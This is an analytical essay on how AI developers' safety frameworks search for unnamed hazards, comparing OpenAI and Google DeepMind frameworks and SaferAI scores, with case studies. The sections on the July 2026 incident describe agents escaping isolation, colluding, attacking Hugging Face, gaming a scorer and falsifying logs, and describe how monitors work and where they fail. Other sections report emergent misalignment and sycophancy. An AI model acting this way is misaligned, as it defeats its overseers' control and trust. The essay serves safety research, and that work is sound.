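In August 2026 OpenAI announced further changes after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promises to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework so that it brings together monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security. These are safeguards, and OpenAI mentions no change in how it looks for new categories of hazard. Its automated monitors could still help find them, because they examine what models do during training and testing. But OpenAI says the monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive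 behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, so someone would have to review strange behaviour that doesn't fit any of these categories.

Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," he said. The beta's promise to look for unknown categories was an attempt to do that, and the rewrite would be a good opportunity to restore that promise.

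OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a third version yet. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the framework to the company's newest model and still linked to the April 2025 version. Later that month, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about how risky an activity is. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass one safety review before it could move from research to use by staff, and another before its public release. OpenAI could ask at each review whether anyone had seen a hazard outside the list, so that the search for new hazards would have a fixed date and people to report to.

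It is also unclear who would run the search, which the beta had explicitly assigned to the Preparedness team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded that team at the end of July. OpenAI denies this and says it has research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, who all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior staff are responsible for separate subjects. The three subjects OpenAI named are its three tracked categories, so no one below Jain may be responsible for a hazard outside them.

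### Google DeepMind's version 3.1

Google published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, with a short section on risk identification. Google looks for potential risks from its models, analyses them and decides which could be significant or severe. It considers what its models can do, how they tend to behave and what they can connect to. It also uses its own risk taxonomies, its staff's knowledge and outside research.

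These sources give a reviewer something specific to request. If Google's internal taxonomies contain thirty domains and the framework covers four, the reviewer could ask why Google left out the other twenty-six. Google also says it continues to assess whether severe risks may arise in other domains. That statement is closer to OpenAI's 2023 promise than the wording of OpenAI's current frameworks is. But the section gives no steps, dates or team, and Google will update its approach only "as appropriate".

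Google says it tries to learn from monitoring its models after release, including from incidents "relating to our frontier safety risk domains", which are the four domains already on its list. If the update agent were Google's and it deleted old programs that a hospital needed to recover from an attack, the incident might fall outside all four. Engineers would probably fix the agent, but nobody would have to tell the people who maintain the list. Google could close this gap by sending those people a summary of every serious incident that doesn't fit a domain.

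Version 3.1 also introduces *tracked capability levels*, which cover significant risks that may appear below the critical capability levels. They make it easier to act on a new hazard, because its discoverer wouldn't have to show that it could cause the worst kind of harm. So far Google has set them only within existing domains, for CBRN threats and for misalignment and AI research. It may add more as its threat modelling develops.

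The table compares the answers to the five questions. The last column covers only Google's section on identification.

| Question | OpenAI, 2023 beta | OpenAI, version 2 | OpenAI, governance framework | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does the search work? | Follow research and monitor misuse | "Holistic risk assessment", with no steps | "Structured processes", not described, and the same holistic assessment | Sources listed, but no steps |
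| Who runs it? | Preparedness team | No team named | No team named | No team named |
| How often? | Continually, with a monthly report | Categories "periodically", framework yearly | Framework at least every twelve months | Ongoing |
| What would add a category? | A written case with evidence for and against | Five criteria | A foreseeable and material risk of severe harm | A finding that severe or significant risks may arise in another domain |
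| What record is left? | Reports and decisions that the board and staff can see | Reports to the Safety Advisory Group, with its decisions and reasons | Published log of material changes | None specified |

OpenAI's first framework is still the clearest of the four about who searches for hazards and how often. OpenAI became more precise about how it chooses which categories to track while becoming vaguer about how it looks for candidates.

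### SaferAI's scores for twelve companies

In a study for SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, making 780 judgements in all. For each judgement they published the relevant quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can show exactly which ones it disputes.

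Overall scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere. The table shows the median and the "peer ceiling" for each part of risk management.

| Part | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
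| Overall | 18% | 54% | 36 |

The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary company that matches the best of the twelve on every criterion. Suppose there are only two equally weighted criteria. One company scores 80 per cent on the first and nothing on the second, and another scores nothing on the first and 60 per cent on the second. Their overall scores are 40 and 30 per cent, but the peer ceiling is 70 per cent.

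A company can therefore make a lot of progress on governance by copying its competitors. Copying would still earn it less than half the marks for identification, because some of what the criteria require is missing from every framework. In particular, companies have few good examples of how to find unknown risks, because the frameworks concentrate on predefined categories and don't define a process for detecting new threats.

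The overall score combines all four parts, so a high one doesn't show that a company is good at identification. Anthropic, for example, earned some of its marks for governance, including 75 per cent for having a senior executive in charge of risk. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere scored 25 per cent for mentioning a similar role without much detail. The median for this measure was zero, and Stelling and colleagues don't credit xAI, Amazon or NVIDIA with such a role. Seven of the twelve companies also scored nothing for involving internal auditors.

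Someone in either position could check whether the search for hazards took place, and could do so without being responsible for releasing the model. If nobody has that job, the people who want to release a model may also decide whether the search was good enough.

The scores measure written commitments, so a developer could score well for a search it never runs. Stelling and colleagues also checked only whether a commitment was present, not its quality, and many of the scores depend on the scorer's judgement.

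The study also measures how closely companies follow SaferAI's own procedure, proposed by Campos and colleagues. Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos worked on both the study and the proposal. A company with a different but equally good method could lose marks. For unknown risks, the criteria focus on open-ended red-teaming, so a developer that relied on premortems, outside proposals and usage data might get little credit. OpenAI's and Google's vague wording would probably score badly under any reasonable criteria, but small differences between companies' scores shouldn't be treated as important.

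The scores also predate OpenAI's governance framework, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and version 3.1 of Google's framework. A reviewer can still use the criteria to score the current documents.

### How developers could reply

In a talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, the speaker said that the company would never come up with some unknown unknowns by "just sitting in the room and thinking deeply". OpenAI therefore releases models carefully and learns from what people do with them, a practice it calls *iterative deployment*. This is a fair defence of the practice, although it finds these hazards only after release. A developer that relies on deployment to find hazards should also describe who reads the findings and how a new hazard gets from them to its list of tracked hazards.

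Developers could also reply that a framework is meant to be narrow. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks receive enough attention, and Google has other safety practices for risks outside its framework. This justifies keeping the list of tracked categories short, but not leaving out an explanation of how the company produced it, which would take half a page.

Another likely reply is that the field is too young for fixed procedures. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural, because other industries have had decades to develop their methods. They suggest that current frameworks work better as tools for a company's own learning than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account. If so, a company has even more reason to record each search, since it can't learn which methods work without knowing what each one found. It can still change its method every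 year, as long as it says what it changed.

California's Senate Bill 53 gives developers a reason to be vague. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. A company that promised monthly reports and wrote none for a year could be fined up to $12 million if a court treated each missing report as a separate violation. A company that promises only to consider risks "as appropriate" is much harder to fine. A company's lawyers may therefore delete the details most useful to a reviewer.

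A regulator could change this incentive by requiring developers to describe their search, so that omitting the description would also be a violation. A developer can also lower its risk of a violation by promising only what it is sure to do. Two searches a year, each with a written result, are easier to carry out than a process that runs "continually", and easier for outsiders to verify.

### Telling a procedure from a statement of intent

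The developer of the update agent could publish something like this:

> Every March and September, our head of hazard research runs a two-day search for hazards with six people, two of them from outside the company. They hold a premortem, review incidents since the last search and examine findings from open-ended tests of our newest model. They record every candidate. Within 30 days, the head of hazard research adds each one to the framework, merges it with an existing entry, monitors it or rejects it, and writes down the reason. We publish the number of candidates and what we decided.

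The searches would take the six participants a total of 24 working days a year, plus time to prepare and to decide on the candidates. The passage answers four of the five questions without revealing dangerous information or committing the company to tracking any new hazard. The developer would also need to publish its criteria for adding a category.

A reviewer can use the checklist below on any framework. Completing the last three rows usually requires the developer's records, which a regulator can request more easily than a member of the public can.

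| What to check | Statement of intent | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Method | "We consider a wide range of risks" | Named steps that another team could repeat |
| Owner | "We" or "the company" | A named role, including for hazards outside the current categories |
| Timing | "Continually" or "periodically" | A date, an interval or a specific event, such as the end of a training run |
| Adding a category | "We will update our approach as appropriate" | Written criteria, a person who decides and a deadline |
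| Changes between versions | A list of highlights | Every dropped commitment, with a reason |
| Rejected candidates | No record | A dated list with reasons and conditions for reconsidering |
| Route from tests and incidents | Findings lead to fixes | Findings that fit no category also go to the person who maintains the list |
| Evidence that the search took place | A policy document | The latest report, with the participants' names and the candidates they found |

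## Can a procedure find hazards no one has named?

A developer could run every procedure described so far, on schedule and with good records, and still find only hazards that somebody has already described. A sceptic would say that it can't expect anything else. The argument is much older than AI. In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how he can look for something when he doesn't know what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Applied to hazards, the argument runs:

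1. To search for a hazard, a team needs a description of it. Without one, the team wouldn't recognise the hazard when it saw it.
2. Nobody has described an unnamed hazard.
3. Therefore no team can search for an unnamed hazard.

Some methods can find only hazards that someone has already named. A literature search needs search terms, and an automated test such as Bloom needs a behaviour to look for. If the same is true of every method, OpenAI's 2023 promise to look for unknown categories of risk was impossible to keep, and developers should concentrate on the hazards they know.

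### Noticing first and naming later

The first premise is too strong. People who know what normally happens can notice something abnormal without having a description of it. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a research student at Cambridge, was reading charts from a radio telescope when she saw a smudge that looked like neither an ordinary source nor interference. It came from a pulsar, a kind of star that nobody had knowingly observed. Theorists had predicted such stars in the 1930s, but Bell didn't need their description to notice the signal.

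A developer can do the same by asking testers to write down anything they didn't expect. The testers need a good idea of normal behaviour, but no list of hazards. This works only if the hazard shows up in something people examine, it looks different from what they expect, and somebody works out what harm could follow. The bank run from earlier sections wouldn't look different, because each transfer looks like good service.

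The sceptic also overlooks searches that produce the description of a hazard. Guide words, for example, can lead a team to a hazard that nobody has written down. The team doesn't need to observe anything odd or have a model to test, but it must recognise the one dangerous combination among many harmless or silly ones.

| Method | How it could reach an unnamed hazard |
|---|---|
| Open-ended red-teaming, automated capability discovery | Testers notice unexpected behaviour and ask what harm it could do |
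| Usage data, monitoring, reports from users | Analysts notice an unexpected pattern, often after release |
| Guide words, aspect-by-aspect analysis, premortems, scenarios | Participants combine familiar parts in a new way |
| Tests for a listed behaviour, ratings of a fixed list | Only by accident, if somebody notices something else along the way |
| Literature searches and taxonomies | They can't, because somebody has already described every entry, although it may be new to the developer |

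Three surprises from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how often this happens. All three came to light, so they can't show how many hazards remain hidden.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training (*fine-tuning*) on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice. About one in five of its answers to a selected set of questions were harmful. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

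Researchers had already named parts of this hazard. They had worried about misaligned models for years, and in 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples were harmless. But few people seem to have expected that training a model in one bad behavior would lead to so many others. Before publication, Betley's team showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results and asked how surprising each would be. Those researchers found the actual results highly surprising.

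The team found the effect by accident while studying whether models could describe habits they had learned in training. They noticed the odd answers first and named the effect afterwards, as we would expect from the reply to the sceptic. Naming it also helped, and by June 2025 researchers at OpenAI had linked it to particular patterns of activity inside a model and largely reversed it with a little further training.

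Frameworks covered the general danger of a misaligned model, but not this kind of fine-tuning as a route to it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards against a misaligned model once that model has High capability in certain areas. But a footnote says that fine-tuned versions of a model below that level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe their capabilities have increased significantly. Fine-tuning on insecure code changes how a model tends to behave, not how capable it is, so under this rule a developer would have no reason to look at the fine-tuned model again.

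People who are looking for anything odd can still miss emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained another version of their model that gave misaligned answers only when a question contained a particular trigger. Testers who didn't know the trigger would have seen an apparently normal model.

### Sycophancy and emotional reliance

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. Users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the results of its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to release the update.

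Sycophancy already had a name. Perez and colleagues had measured it in 2022, and Sharma and colleagues studied its causes in 2023. Emotional reliance on chatbots was an older concern. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, wrote about how quickly people became attached to it. OpenAI's own testers had seen signs of attachment to GPT-4o in 2024.

The company didn't track either hazard in its framework. Ten days before the update, OpenAI had said in the framework that it would continue to study its models' "relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being, but as separate work. The scale became clearer only through usage data. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it in a given week. With about 800 million weekly users, that is more than a million people. OpenAI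 then added emotional reliance to its standard tests before release.

Both hazards already had names, so this case doesn't show whether a procedure can find an unnamed one. It does show how easily a developer can set aside an observation that fits no category. The testers had only a feeling that something was wrong, while the people who favoured the release had good test scores. A rule requiring someone to investigate such a feeling before release would have given it more weight.

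### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

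Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. A team using guide words might have found this cause by applying "no" to the assumption that each task had a solution, then asking what a very persistent agent would do.

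The table compares the risks that OpenAI had named in its 2025 framework with what investigators found.

| Named in OpenAI's 2025 framework | Reported after the attack |
|---|---|
| A model skilled at hacking gets around its isolated test environment and monitoring | Agents left their test environment and reached the internet |
| A model carries out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Agents ran an attack that lasted several days |
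| A model undermines safeguards, for example through deception | Agents tried to falsify records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated |
| A model colludes with the models that oversee it | Agents colluded with other agents that were taking the same test |
| No entry for cooperation among separate agents | Hundreds of agents assigned one another tasks and shared results |

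OpenAI had therefore named most of the dangerous abilities, though it had put autonomy and undermining safeguards among its Research Categories instead of tracking them. The clearest gap was cooperation among agents that had no reason to know about one another. However, the EU Code, which OpenAI had signed, includes collusion with other models among its sources of risk, and the MIT repository has a heading for multi-agent risks. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of agents acting offensively without authorisation, but people had already described the general danger.

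The details still surprised people who study such dangers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, lists five things she had wrong beforehand. For instance, she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately or that one had started several others. She had also expected them to be looking for the test's answers, though many already had them. She found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Of her five surprises, this willingness to make sacrifices for other agents may come closest to a hazard that nobody had listed.

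Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's report as a series of missed signals. The timeline in OpenAI's report shows that staff noticed parts of the problem three times before the attack:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents that were communicating during a hacking test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
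- On 5 July, after the shared service failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down and made repairs, and the hacking tests resumed two days later.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after another alert and an exchange of evidence with Hugging Face.

The staff noticed something unexpected, which is the first step that the reply to the sceptic requires, but then treated it mainly as a security fault to repair. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents hadn't yet understood the significance of the agents' communication. If someone had added "isolated agents find ways to cooperate" to a list of candidate hazards in May, a team would have had about six weeks to consider what hundreds of such agents might do together.

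Counting unusual events wouldn't necessarily have helped. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly constant even though the more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, had risen sharply.

Future hazards may also be harder to notice. Cotra points out that these agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. She reports that some of their techniques still affected the logs that the investigators read. OpenAI says it saw attempts to manipulate records of the agents' actions, but none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. A team can't rely on spotting oddities in its logs if the model can remove them.

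### How much do hazard searches miss in other industries?

Chemical companies have searched for hazards systematically for decades, so their accidents are a useful test. In *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), the US Chemical Safety Board reviewed 167 serious incidents involving uncontrolled chemical reactions between 1980 and 2001. More than 60 per cent of the incidents for which it had some information about causes involved poor practices for identifying or evaluating hazards. Yet for more than 90 per cent of the incidents, publicly available literature had already described the hazard.

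That result suggests that missed hazards are usually known to somebody. It can't show what share of hazards a method such as HAZOP finds, because hazards that are found and removed don't cause accidents. If a company finds and removes 95 of 100 hazards, any accidents will come from the other 5. A study of those accidents alone would suggest that the method misses everything.

Safety researchers call an accident *atypical* if standard hazard identification missed it because it differed from what analysts expected to go wrong. Paltrinieri and colleagues (2012) examined two such accidents. In 2001, stored ammonium nitrate exploded at a factory in Toulouse and killed about thirty people. In 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot in England and formed a vapour cloud that exploded. Safety planners had concentrated on other accidents, such as large fires at Buncefield.

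Both kinds of explosion had happened before. Ammonium nitrate had destroyed much of the German town of Oppau in 1921, and clouds of petrol vapour had exploded at other depots before 2005. Paltrinieri and colleagues therefore recommend better ways to collect early warnings and use them in risk analysis. An AI developer can follow this advice even if it hasn't solved the problem of unnamed hazards. For example, it can make someone responsible for checking each new incident elsewhere against its own list of hazards.

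The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the term *completeness uncertainty* for what nuclear risk analyses omit, and distinguishes between causes that analysts knowingly leave out and causes they don't know about. In 1978 a committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the Reactor Safety Study, which used fault trees and event trees. The committee concluded that such trees can never be complete in a mathematical sense, and that what matters is whether analysts can show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions to the risk.

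It is difficult to show that a procedure can find hazards no one has named, because an omission can look small until it causes an accident. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire, which spread along electrical cables and disabled many safety systems at once. Analysts knew that cables could burn but had paid little attention to fire as a way to defeat several safeguards together. Fire is now a standard part of nuclear risk assessment.

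### Estimating what a search has missed

Suppose that two teams search for hazards independently. One finds 20, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it has also found half of all the hazards there are, its 15 must be half the total:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together, the teams have found 25 different hazards, so about 5 remain unfound. This method is called *capture-recapture* because ecologists use it to estimate animal populations from the share of marked animals they catch again. Even if all the method's assumptions hold, the estimate is subject to chance, and the true total could be anywhere from 25 to about 36.

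The method assumes that finding a hazard on one list makes it no more likely to be on the other. Teams that have read the same papers break this assumption. Imagine that there are really 44 hazards, of which published papers describe 24:

| | Described in papers | Not described | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards that exist | 24 | 20 | 44 |
| Found by the first team | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Found by the second team | 13 | 2 | 15 |
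| Expected on both lists | 9.75 | 0.2 | about 10 |

The teams would again calculate a total of 30 and conclude that 5 hazards remain, when the true number is 19. Their lists overlap so much because the teams learned about the same hazards from the same papers. A developer can reduce this error by choosing teams with different backgrounds and having them work separately, or by making separate estimates for hazards inside and outside the literature. The estimate for hazards outside the literature would be very uncertain, because the lists would share so few of them.

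Software engineers have tested capture-recapture on reviews of software documents. Briand and colleagues (2000) found that no version of the method was accurate enough with too few reviewers, and that the method could substantially underestimate the number of defects. They recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

The result also depends on how the developer merges entries. If a stricter reviewer counts only 8 of the 10 hazards as shared, the estimated total rises to 37.5. The developer should therefore settle its merging rule before it compares the lists.

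Another method estimates how likely the next report is to contain something new. Suppose that a developer has 60 reports, each describing one hazard, and that 12 of them describe a hazard that no other report mentions. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next report will describe a new hazard is:

12 / 60 = 0.2, or one in five

To see why, we can take out one report at a time and check whether any of the other 59 mention the same hazard. For 12 of the 60 reports, none do. Alan Turing developed the idea behind this method during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

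A developer can use this estimate to decide when to stop searching. If one in every five further reports is likely to describe a new hazard, the developer should probably continue. If it had 600 reports and only 6 described a hazard seen once, the chance that the next report would describe a new hazard would be one in a hundred, and the developer might learn more by changing its method. The estimate applies only to further reports from the same kind of source. If all 60 reports came from security engineers, it is little help in predicting what a nurse would report. It also doesn't measure how serious the next new hazard would be.

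Neither method counts hazards that no team could find. If the example also included 100 hazards that appear only after a model has run for a year, the teams would still find 20 and 15, with 10 in common, and would still estimate a total of 30. Similarly, Ziosi and colleagues say that where they list few open problems, researchers may not have explored the area well enough to state them. A high estimate of missing hazards is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one may only mean that every team looked in the same places.

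### Safeguards that don't need the hazard's name

Some safeguards work without a description of the hazard. The concrete building around many nuclear reactors helps contain radioactive material whether a pump failed or somebody started a fire. Nuclear regulators require several layers of protection and generous safety margins partly because they know their analyses are incomplete. AI developers have begun to use similar methods.

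One approach is *staged release*, in which a developer gives a model more freedom and more users in steps, as OpenAI now does with its reviews before staff use and public release. This limits the damage from a hazard that appears early, if the developer notices it and can still withdraw the model, which is impossible once the weights are published.

Staged release works less well when a hazard appears only with many users. In the bank run described earlier, the agents tried to withdraw $25 billion from a bank that could raise $20 billion in a day. If only a tenth of the customers had agents, the same rumour would lead to withdrawals of $2.5 billion, which the bank could pay. The bank would fail only if more than four-fifths of them had agents when the rumour came.

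A developer can also monitor everything a model does for signs of trouble. OpenAI introduced such a system in August 2026. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators, which can alert staff. OpenAI estimated that the system uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so a developer has a financial reason to leave some activity unmonitored.

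According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system. In this replay, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had designed the system after studying the incident, so a good result was likely. A September case is better evidence. When a model in training reached the internet through a configuration mistake, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

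Both cases involved the same kind of behaviour. General monitoring can work without a description of the harm, but it needs a line that the model must not cross, such as the boundary of its test environment. A chatbot crosses no such line when a user becomes dependent on it, and neither do agents when they move their owners' savings. To catch those hazards, a developer would also have to monitor what happens to users and institutions.

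Several layers of safeguards protect against an unnamed hazard only if they don't all fail for the same reason. In July the agents got around their isolation by using a service meant to give them safe access to software. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access and has teams of models try to escape or contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach. These tests should catch a repeat of the attack, but they test for a hazard OpenAI now knows about.

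Safety margins allow for errors in a developer's estimates. OpenAI, for instance, treats the best performance it can get from a model in a test as a lower bound on what users might achieve. A developer that expects testers to miss some of a model's ability can prepare safeguards before the model reaches a threshold. But a wide margin on one hazard, such as biological knowledge, does not protect against a different one, such as a bank run.

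Limits on resources and permissions cover more hazards. A developer could cap how many agents run at once, how long each may work, or how much money they may move in total. If the bank's customers all used one developer's agents, a limit of $5 billion a day in transfers from any one bank would prevent those agents from emptying it, even if nobody at the developer had thought of a bank run. The limit would also delay customers with good reasons to move their money, and it wouldn't bind other companies' agents. Somebody must also already suspect that too much of something could be dangerous in order to choose to limit it.
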